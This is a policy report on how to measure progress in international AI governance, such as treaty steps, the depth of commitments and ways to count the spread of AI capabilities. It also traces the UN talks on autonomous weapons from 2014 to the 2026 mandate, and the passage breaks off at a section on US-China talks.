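# Indicators of progress in international AI governance and their link to proliferation risk

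## What counts as progress and what counts as proliferation

International AI governance consists of the treaties, recommendations, summit declarations and committees through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The United States and China hold separate talks, and governments issue joint declarations at AI summits. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has opened a treaty on AI for signature. The UN has also created new bodies on AI.

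Observers judge progress in international AI governance by indicators that anyone can observe and count, such as signatures or ratifications. Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the ability to make or use one, to more states or to non-state groups. Commentary on AI often treats the two as one, assuming that diplomatic progress limits the spread of dangerous capabilities and that diplomatic failure allows it. That may be right, but a count of signatures doesn't show what is in arsenals or available to download, so testing the assumption requires measuring diplomatic progress and proliferation separately.

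### The steps of an agreement

A treaty goes through about ten steps from an idea to a working restraint. The steps with specific dates are its milestones, and most of them leave a public record.

| Step | What happens | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda item | A body agrees to take up the subject | The meeting's agenda |
| Mandate to discuss | States authorise a group to exchange views and report back | The decision that creates the group |
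| Mandate to negotiate | States authorise a group to draft an agreement | The wording of the new decision |
| Agreed text | Negotiators settle the wording | A final draft with no disputed passages left in brackets |
| Adoption | States formally fix the form and content | The conference report or voting record |
| Signature | An authorised representative signs for the state | The treaty's official status list |
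| Ratification | The state consents to be bound | A dated entry in the status list |
| Entry into force | The treaty becomes law for the states that consented | A notice from the treaty's official keeper |
| Implementation | Governments change laws, orders and budgets | National legislation and reports |
| Verified compliance | Inspectors or monitors check what parties do | Inspection reports and published data |

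A mandate to discuss can differ from a mandate to negotiate by only one verb, but a group limited to discussion can meet for years without having to produce a text. If the group decides by consensus, any single state can prevent it from moving on to negotiations.

Signing a treaty attracts publicity but commits a state to fairly little. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that under the usual form of signature, a state takes on no positive obligations. It signals an intention to join later, and in the meantime it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. To be bound, it must ratify, and there is generally no deadline for that. Even after its parliament has voted in favor, the state must deposit a signed document with the treaty's official keeper, the depositary. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties, and for these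 the date that counts is normally the day the document reaches headquarters in New York. The UN publishes the status of these treaties in an online database, which makes ratification easy to check.

Even a count of ratifications can be misleading. A state that joins the CCW has to accept only two of its protocols, the separate agreements that cover particular weapons, so the number of CCW parties doesn't show how many states a future protocol on autonomous weapons would bind.

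Verification is the hardest step to reach. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors into their nuclear facilities. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes this degree of outside control as unprecedented for a voluntary agreement. AI has no equivalent inspection system yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways to build one and warns that more efficient algorithms, or training runs split across many sites, could make verification much harder.

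### Output, outcome and impact

Governance researchers use three terms to distinguish completing a step from changing the world, which *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* sets out in its review of the field. Output is what the process produces, such as a regulation or a report. Outcome is the change in behaviour among the people or organisations it targets. Impact is the change in the problem itself.

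Oil tanker regulation illustrates the difference between outputs, outcomes and impacts. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but for more than two decades they discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and almost all owners fitted the tanks. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) use this case in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* to show what enforcement adds. The rule on tanks was the output and the fitted tanks were the outcome. The impact would be less oil in the water, which can be confirmed only by measuring the water.

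For AI, an agreed text on autonomous weapons would be an output. If an army cancelled a purchase because of the text, that would be an outcome. If fewer states or armed groups ended up with such weapons than otherwise would have, that would be an impact.

### Binding, precise, and supervised by whom

Two agreements can stand at the same step and ask for very different things. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, rate agreements on three scales:

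- Obligation: how far the rule legally binds the states that accept it.
- Precision: how clearly the rule defines what they must do, may do or must not do.
- Delegation: how much authority they have given to a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rule.

An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all of them. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East-West commitments on security in Europe, was moderately precise and deliberately non-binding. Its signatories specified that nobody could register it with the UN as a treaty. An outsider can look for this kind of detail when a government describes a political promise as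 if it were law.

A legally binding commitment can still be weak in practice. Most arms control agreements copy a clause from the 1963 test ban that lets a state withdraw if, in its own judgement, extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article VI of the NPT legally binds parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but the wording is so general that a breach would be very hard to prove.

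None of the scales measures whether states obey a rule or how much it demands of them. Abbott and colleagues leave both out on purpose, because if obedience were part of the definition, nobody could ask whether legal form makes states more obedient. They also don't claim that harder law is always better. International protection of the ozone layer began in 1985 with a binding convention that consisted mostly of general appeals, and the far more precise Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The ozone talks would have looked weak to anyone scoring them in 1986, which is a reason not to dismiss a weak first text too quickly.

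### Why a long list of signatures can mislead

Downs and colleagues use "depth" to describe how much a treaty demands, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance with a shallow treaty is unremarkable. They compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes, since an orchestra that has stopped rehearsing can keep its count low by choosing easier pieces.

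Their best example comes from Cold War arms control. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, required real cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both sides already planned roughly that much growth, so either could comply fully and change very little.

They explain why shallow treaties are common with a simple model of two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff and agree to cut it. A bigger cut benefits both countries more, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. The deal holds only if the punishment for cheating is at least as large as the gain. In their example, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. States that are unwilling to punish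 each other will therefore tend to sign shallow agreements that hold without punishment.

Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others, whom Downs and colleagues label the managerial school, disagree. They hold that states mostly keep their promises without threats, and that breaches come from vague wording, weak administrations or events outside a government's control. The treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe is also awkward for the enforcement view, because it looks deep and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede this, but point out that the Soviet political system was nearing its end, so nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done without a treaty. Their measure of depth always has this weakness, because it depends on estimating what would have happened otherwise. They suggest basing the estimate on the situation at signing or the trend before it,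 and admit that both are crude.

Deeper agreements may also attract fewer members. Downs and colleagues suspected that agreements with many parties tend to be shallow, but said they did not know whether states face a trade-off between depth and membership. Later research on environmental treaties gives the idea some support. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, in *Intergovernmental Institutions*, report that more binding, precise or ambitious treaties may deter some states but produce larger changes in the ones that join. Side-payments to reluctant states can reduce this trade-off.

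AI governance already has a striking case. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, count 193 countries behind the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. For the Council of Europe's treaty on AI they count 18 countries plus the European Union. On a scoreboard UNESCO wins by ten to one. Yet the UNESCO text is voluntary by design, and no signatory had ratified the Council of Europe treaty by March 2026, so at that point neither document legally bound anyone. (Strictly speaking, countries did not sign the UNESCO text at all. UNESCO's General Conference adopted it.)

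*Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary of the field by the British research programme K4DD, explains that non-binding texts attract participants more easily because they carry no built-in penalty for non-compliance. That seems correct. But if a text is popular because governments can break it without penalty, its popularity is weak evidence that anyone will behave differently. K4DD's inference that the UNESCO text's wide adoption makes it, in theory, among the most effective instruments available therefore doesn't follow. Non-binding texts are still useful because governments can adopt them quickly, and over the years they sometimes shape expectations or become law, but the number of adopters doesn't measure these effects.

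*The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* offers a better way to count ratifications, weighting each by the member's share of world GDP. Nearly every country belongs to the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity, but the United States does not, and the convention scores 0.714 out of 1. An AI version might weight states by their share of advanced chips or leading models. It would still miss depth, because the same commitment can require much more of one signatory than of another. For example, a state that never planned to buy autonomous weapons gives up nothing by promising not to field them.

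### What counts as proliferation, and in what units

Nuclear proliferation is comparatively easy to count because bombs are physical objects and few states have them. Arms control writers call growth in existing arsenals vertical proliferation and the arrival of new holders horizontal proliferation. SALT II allowed a great deal of vertical growth without adding any nuclear states. AI raises the horizontal question, who can obtain what, for at least three kinds of danger, and each needs its own unit of counting.

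An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Because these weapons involve hardware, analysts can still count the states that hold or make them, transfers from sellers to buyers, and the armed groups that have used them. But the autonomy is largely in the software. Two drones with identical hardware may differ only in whether a person has to approve the strike, and an update can quickly remove that difference. Analysts therefore have to specify whether they are counting weapons that could work without a human or weapons that someone has used that way.

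Counting hardware is not a useful way to track the spread of cyberattack capability, which is an AI model's ability to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. A list of holders is close to useless once a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it, because the developer can't know who has a copy and can't recall it. A more practical measure is the number of months between the first model anywhere to reach a given score on a hacking test and the first freely downloadable model to match it. This download gap shows when everybody else will have a capability, whereas the gap between countries suggests when a rival power's developers will have it. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

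Help with biological or chemical weapons also comes as advice from a model, so the same count of months applies, but the test is harder to design. The useful measurement is uplift, which is how much better people perform on relevant tasks with the model than with ordinary sources such as a search engine. Even with large uplift, a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a downloadable model that gives such help spreads only part of the ability to make a weapon.

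Finke observes that, among the conditions under which states might relax a limit on AI development, those that are easiest to verify are generally less accurate guides to the risk. Anyone can check whether a fixed expiry date has passed, but that is no evidence of whether AI has become safer. The same trade-off applies to all of these units. The number of states that own a drone is easy to establish but is a poor measure of danger. Uplift measures the danger much more closely, but it is much harder to establish.

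### Two claims about cause

The usual argument for urgency in AI diplomacy is that agreements slow proliferation and stalled talks speed it up. Talks count as stalled here if they continue but their mandate, text and participants' positions have stopped moving towards an agreement.

The claim that stalled negotiations speed up proliferation does not follow from the claim that agreements slow it. Even if agreements do slow the spread, a failed negotiation would by itself leave the pace unchanged. The spread would quicken only if governments reacted to the stall, for instance by concluding that their rivals will never accept limits and placing orders of their own. That could well happen, but showing it would require separate evidence.

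Both claims also need an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Mitchell and colleagues describe one method, the Oslo-Potsdam solution, which places an institution on a scale from the result expected with no agreement to the best result its members could have achieved together. Suppose a capability would become freely downloadable after 12 months with no agreement and after 36 months under the best possible one. An agreement that delays it to 18 months has achieved 6 of the 24 months available, or a quarter. People will mainly dispute the 12-month estimate, partly because a treaty can be wrongly credited for restraint by states that would have held back anyway (a selection effect).

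Average effects can also be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues find that statistical studies of environmental treaties are generally pessimistic, while case studies often find at least moderate effects. This is possibly because statistical studies estimate an average effect across all members, while case studies examine the effect on particular members. For weapons, the effect on a few states may be all that matters. An agreement that stopped two major exporters would be very important, even if its average effect was weak because it changed nothing for 150 other states.

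A slower spread would not prove that an agreement caused the slowdown. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* similarly distinguishes evidence that tobacco policies work from evidence that adopting a treaty reduced consumption. A government can restrict exports of chips or weapons without a treaty. Prices also matter. In 1996, Downs and colleagues saw signs that the nuclear non-proliferation regime was weakening because the relative cost of nuclear weapons had declined.

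A weapon's rapid spread may also be the cause of stalled talks rather than the result, because states that already own the weapon have less reason to ban it. Dates help to distinguish the two cases. If governments were placing orders before the talks lost momentum, the stall can't have started the buying.

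## The UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are the longest-running diplomatic process on AI, and they have produced a long record of dated mandates, drafts and votes. That record makes them a good case for studying how to tell a stalled negotiation from a slow one. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose most recent protocol, on unexploded shells and other explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. The CCW has 128 parties, and under its consensus rule any of them can block a decision.

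### Seminars, experts and principles, 2014 to 2019

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It lasted four days in May 2014, and similar meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. At these meetings, specialists gave talks, governments responded, and the chair wrote a non-binding report. The United States had modest aims for them. Its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014) recommended looking at how governments review new weapons, which might produce a set of best practices by 2016.

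At the end of 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference (these are held about every five years) replaced the seminars with a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite the name, any party can send its diplomats. The group first met in November 2017. By the summer of 2018, 26 countries wanted a full ban, according to *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018), but the group could agree only to recommend more non-binding talks. In November 2018, Russia and a few other states stopped the CCW from moving the subject to a higher level, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*.

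The group's main product in these years was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's parties endorsed in November 2019. Among other things, the principles affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Human Rights Watch (2019) had criticized an earlier draft for not including a binding instrument even as a possible goal, although most states present had asked for one. The complaint was fair, because the principles largely restate obligations that governments already had, so endorsing them required very little.

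### Deadlock and a new formula, 2020 to 2023

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the next chance to start negotiations. That month, US official Josh Dorosin told the Geneva talks that the United States preferred "the development of a non-binding code of conduct", Truthout reported. The conference ended without a conclusive agreement after eight years of discussion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible.

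The expert group's next session opened in March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia resisted the opening of the meeting, alleging discriminatory barriers to its participation. Switzerland replied that it had no travel restrictions on Russian officials. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*, the United Kingdom pointed out that COVID rules had kept it and a few other states away from the December conference, and that none of them had held it up. After two days, the Brazilian chair switched to an informal format so that delegates could talk. Russia then blocked a request to keep the live stream running, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The consensus rule had allowed a dispute unrelated to autonomous weapons to take up two days of a short session.

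In late 2023 the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The CCW's parties also gave the expert group a new three-year mandate to "consider and formulate", by consensus, the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group under that mandate, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a speech that the Government of the Netherlands published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The formula let supporters of a treaty work on a text that could become one, while opponents could treat the same text as material for voluntary guidelines.

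### The text of September 2026

In den Bosch put forward a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By 4 September 2026 the number had reached 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. For the first time, a majority of CCW parties had said they were ready to negotiate from a particular text.

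In den Bosch opened the last session on 31 August by reminding delegates that their task was to produce the elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations, 2026). The next day Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, saying that anything less would undo the progress made. On 4 September the group adopted its report by consensus, after changes that treaty supporters thought had gutted it.

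The report does add an agreed description of autonomous weapons as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the description a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which limited the definition to parts that the weapon needs in order to work. The final wording requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third system may fire, and these roles can change between attacks. Sari concludes that it is not always possible to determine in advance which combination counts as an autonomous weapon.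 The chair held that the new wording means the same as the old and only avoids terms that delegations understood differently. That may explain why everyone could accept it, but the next text's drafters will still have to resolve the disagreement.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group could only report, so the decision on what to do with its elements fell to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. The two main proposals differed in their timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold,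 *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

The Review Conference nearly failed to begin. The previous week, Russia had said it would accept the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings only if there were limits on when observers could speak. It was targeting the European Union, an observer since 1995 that often uses its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). On the Monday, Russia also blocked the Review Conference's agenda. That day the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked delegates in a video message to "prevent the use and spread of these merciless weapons", as quoted in Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026).

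*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings, but his account is specific enough for readers to follow how the wording changed.

| Time | Verb in the draft mandate | What states would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
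| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative | A "protocol" in brackets, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
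| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

As usual, the brackets on Thursday marked wording that at least one delegation rejected. A dispute about purpose had also produced a sentence under which the protocol would primarily "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Friday's "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework convention with protocols attached. During the night the majority gave up the protocol. By two in the morning the draft no longer specified whether the result would be binding, but Russia still reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both terms had been removed from the draft ninety minutes later.

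The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### What the United States and Russia objected to

The United States and Russia wanted a similar result but did not act as a single bloc. Løvold attributes the last refusals, over particular words, to Russia alone. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. A week earlier, the United States had opposed Russia's conditions on observers.

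American officials have given several reasons for resisting treaty negotiations. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) argued that the technology can help armies comply with the laws of war, and that taking such opportunities can matter as much as managing the risks. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty. According to that outlet, Washington feared that a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving applications in the countries that obeyed it. Washington preferred non-binding principles like those it had just launched at The Hague. JURIST reported that it again favoured voluntary norms in November 2026.

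One persuasive argument is that a badly drafted ban could prohibit a weapon that would save lives by recognising ambulances more reliably than a frightened soldier does. The concern that some states would cheat is a weaker argument for voluntary principles, because a government willing to break a treaty would be unlikely to honour a declaration.

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. In a 2024 working paper that it cited again at the conference, it also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. Most other governments reply that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. If existing law were Russia's whole concern, it should have been fairly easy for Russia to accept a protocol that mainly codified that law, which is roughly what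 Friday's draft offered. But once states write down what a general duty such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians requires of a machine, others can accuse them of breaking a more precise rule.

### Six signs of a stall

It is reasonable to call talks stalled only if the mandate, the text and the positions of the states able to block agreement have all failed to advance over a full mandate period. The mandate is stuck if it is renewed without a stronger verb, and the text is stuck if it gains brackets and its wording weakens from one session to the next. Even when positions are stuck, support can keep growing among states that were never going to block agreement, while the talks remain at the same stage. Missed deadlines, disputes over the agenda and departures to another forum are weaker signs of a stall, because they also occur in negotiations that succeed.

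The mandates have changed as follows.

| Decided | What the group was told to do | With what |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss | Questions about the technology |
| 2016 | Explore and agree on | Possible recommendations on options |
| 2019 | Clarify, consider and develop | Aspects of a "normative and operational framework" |
| 2021 | Consider and elaborate, by consensus | Possible measures |
| 2023 | Consider and formulate, by consensus | A set of elements of an instrument |
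| 2026 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

The verb in the mandate has hardly strengthened. Even "elaborate", the word that ended the November conference, was already in the 2021 mandate. But what the talks are asked to produce has advanced, from possible measures to elements of an instrument and then to the instrument itself. An indicator based only on the verb would miss this change.

The text also shows both progress and setbacks. There was no common draft in 2023, and by 2026 every delegation had accepted one. But the text became weaker whenever a decision was near. Løvold calls the September report heavily watered down, and the November mandate was also weakened. The 76 endorsements refer to versions that predate the final week of drafting, so they don't show that 76 states like the text the group adopted.

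General Assembly votes are the easiest evidence of states' positions to count. The table shows votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes some weeks before the full Assembly. The last column shows campaigners' running totals of states that have ever expressed support for a binding instrument. The totals before 2026 are approximate.

| Year | Main request in the resolution | For | Against | Abstained | States backing a binding instrument |
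|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | About 115 |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | About 120 |
| 2025 | Completion of the elements, with a view to future negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | More than 120 |
| 2026 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 | 130 |

Almost the same number of states voted in favour in 2023 and 2026, but the later resolutions ask for much more, so the count hides some growth in ambition. It also hides a change among the opponents. India voted against in 2023 but was not among the five states that voted against in 2026. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and against in 2025 and 2026. Because the talks operate by consensus, the American switch outweighs all the endorsements that Brazil collected, although losing one vote out of 164 would matter little in a body that decides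 by majority.

Totals for supporters are easy to misuse because different ones circulate. The figure of 130 is a cumulative worldwide count that includes countries outside the CCW. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, which JURIST describes as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The coalition's director put the number of opponents at only about a dozen (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The opponents include Russia and the United States, which were among the five countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, and eight of the 26 most active countries there did not support a binding instrument, by Automated Decision Research's count.

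The talks have a better record on deadlines. Guterres had called for a binding instrument by 2026, and in March 2026 In den Bosch acknowledged that states would realistically miss that date, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. In den Bosch also pointed out that this deadline was outside the remit of the Geneva talks. The expert group met its own deadline, which was to report to the 2026 Review Conference.

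Disputes over procedure have become routine. At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules only if non-governmental organisations were limited to speaking once each, after states had finished, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner", according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegates met informally instead, and the meeting closed "without notable progress", as Stop Killer Robots wrote in *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). A year later, the Eastern European states gave up their right to name the president of the 2026 conference. Reaching Critical Will (2025) said the apparent difficulty of filling the post was unsurprising after such meetings.

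Moving the talks to another forum is so far mostly a threat. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, and the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway to prepare a parallel process just before the conference. The General Assembly has held its own consultations in New York. But its 2026 resolution, which 163 governments supported, still asked the CCW in Geneva to negotiate, and the CCW declined three weeks later.

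By the rule above, the talks were stalled from about 2019 to 2022. There was no common draft, the expert group failed to recommend a way forward, and the main opponents did not change their positions. From 2023 to 2026 the talks as a whole were slow rather than stalled, because the text and the product named in the mandate advanced. But the United States and Russia, which were refusing to negotiate legally binding rules in 2018, were still refusing in 2026.

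### How long other treaties took

The time from the decision to negotiate until adoption is a fairer measure of progress than the total length of the talks. The usual complaint is that the talks have lasted more than a decade, but that alone proves little because most treaties have a long history before formal negotiations begin.

| Agreement | Decision to negotiate | Adoption | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
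| CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war | December 2002 | November 2003 | Under 1 year |
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | September 1997 | Under 1 year |
| Cluster munition ban | February 2007 | May 2008 | 15 months |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | December 2016 | July 2017 | 7 months |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | Under 3 years |
| Arms Trade Treaty | December 2009 | April 2013 | 3 years 4 months |
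| Chemical weapons ban | 1984 | 1992 | About 8 years |
| CCW protocol on cluster munitions | November 2007 | None | Abandoned after 4 years |
| Ban on producing fissile material for weapons | March 1995 | None | More than 31 years so far |

Negotiations on autonomous weapons have arguably not started, since states have yet to decide to negotiate. If 2026 counts as the start, an agreement in 2028 would be quite normal. If it doesn't, the twelve years since 2014 have been a long preliminary phase. By comparison, the CCW's parties took one year to move from discussing explosive remnants of war to negotiating about them.

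The chemical weapons negotiations are the best precedent for being patient with the talks on autonomous weapons. Governments discussed a ban from the late 1960s, began formal negotiations in 1984, spent years revising a draft text and finished in 1992. The deadlock broke partly because a major power changed its position, when the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections at short notice in 1987. A steadily growing majority would not have had the same effect. For autonomous weapons, what the United States and Russia will accept is therefore a better indicator of progress than the number of supporters.

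The opposite case is the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body of 65 states that also works by consensus. It negotiated the chemical weapons ban and most of the nuclear test ban, but has produced no treaty since 1996. In 1995 its members agreed on a mandate to negotiate an end to the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Apart from a brief start in 1998, those negotiations have not taken place. In most years the members have failed even to agree on a programme of work. The talks on autonomous weapons have made more progress, with regular sessions on substance and an agreed text. But the Conference has kept meeting for three decades while stalled, so continued meetings alone are not evidence of progress.

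A mandate to negotiate can fail to produce an agreement. In 2007 the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate" a proposal on cluster munitions, and in 2011 they gave up without a protocol. Getting the same word into the mandate on autonomous weapons, which treaty supporters fought for until half past three in the morning, would still have been a real milestone.

The UN General Assembly can still adopt a treaty that has been blocked in a forum requiring consensus. India blocked the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at its final conference. In both cases, supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, but they would first need a finished text.

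### How states left the CCW twice before

Supporters of a treaty often mention the more drastic option of negotiating one outside the CCW. After the 2021 failure, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots saw the same conditions that had led to the landmine and cluster munition treaties, both of which began with a disappointing CCW conference.

In May 1996, the CCW's First Review Conference ended with tighter rules on landmines instead of the ban that a growing number of states wanted. That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a ban by December 1997. Austria wrote a draft, which states discussed at meetings in Europe. The formal negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997 and lasted less than three weeks, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds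 majority. The United States attended but withdrew when it did not get the exceptions it asked for, including one for its mines in Korea. In December, 122 states signed the ban.

The second departure followed the Third Review Conference in November 2006, which refused to start negotiations on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway announced its own process the same day. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo committed to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008, and they adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. CCW member states agreed to hold their own negotiations on cluster munitions nine months after the Oslo meeting, very possibly because the CCW now had a competing process.

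These treaties were negotiated quickly because states had to accept the aim before they joined, there was a deadline, and no state had a veto. Supporters can copy all three conditions. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, which helped lead the cluster munition process, were also among the seven sponsors of the 2026 proposal. The drawback was that the United States, Russia and China stayed outside both treaties.

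A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to negotiate than the landmine ban in two ways. A landmine is a distinct physical object, whereas the September text leaves it unclear where an autonomous weapon begins and ends. The political climate is also worse. Le Poidevin notes that several European states have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because they feel threatened by Russia, and some of those governments would have to join any new treaty for it to include Europe's armies.

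### Two readings of the 2026 mandate

In a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the November decision as "a significant step forward" and stressed that states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument. This view has more merit than most campaigners admit. Every earlier mandate was for something short of an instrument. The new one has an end date, leaves a binding protocol possible, and keeps the United States and Russia involved.

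The vague wording has a promising precedent. The CCW's 2002 mandate on explosive remnants of war also referred only to "an instrument" and left its legal status open, and the parties adopted a binding protocol within a year. A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. The General Assembly used that verb in 2019, on a Russian initiative, to launch work on a convention against cybercrime, which it adopted five years later.

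Max Tegmark takes the opposing view in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), arguing that consensus produced "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". The case for this view rests on what the drafters removed. The 2002 mandate required states to negotiate, and the 2019 one specified a convention. The 2026 mandate does neither, and Russia had "negotiate" and any mention of prohibitions deleted. A document that only restated existing law would fulfil the mandate. Each objecting state can also block twice, first when the expert group settles the text and again when the parties decide on its legal form. Stop Killer Robots had already called a mandate with no specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources" and said states should reject it.

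The sceptics have the stronger argument about legal force. The favourable precedents depended on major powers that were eventually willing to accept a treaty, and neither the United States nor Russia has shown any sign of that. The Swiss are right that the mandate is a step, but it is a smaller one than their release implied, because it falls between a mandate to discuss and a mandate to negotiate. The 2027 drafts should show which reading is closer. The mandate will have been worth having if prohibitions return to the text and survive a session that Russia attends. If the group instead spends its first year debating what "instrument" means, states that want a treaty will have lost little by preparing one elsewhere.

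## US-China talks on AI

The United States and China discuss AI in private and then each publish a short account, so outsiders don't have the drafts and recorded votes that they can study from the autonomous weapons talks. The best way to judge progress is to compare the two accounts and then check whether both governments did what they announced.

### One meeting, one sentence and a long gap

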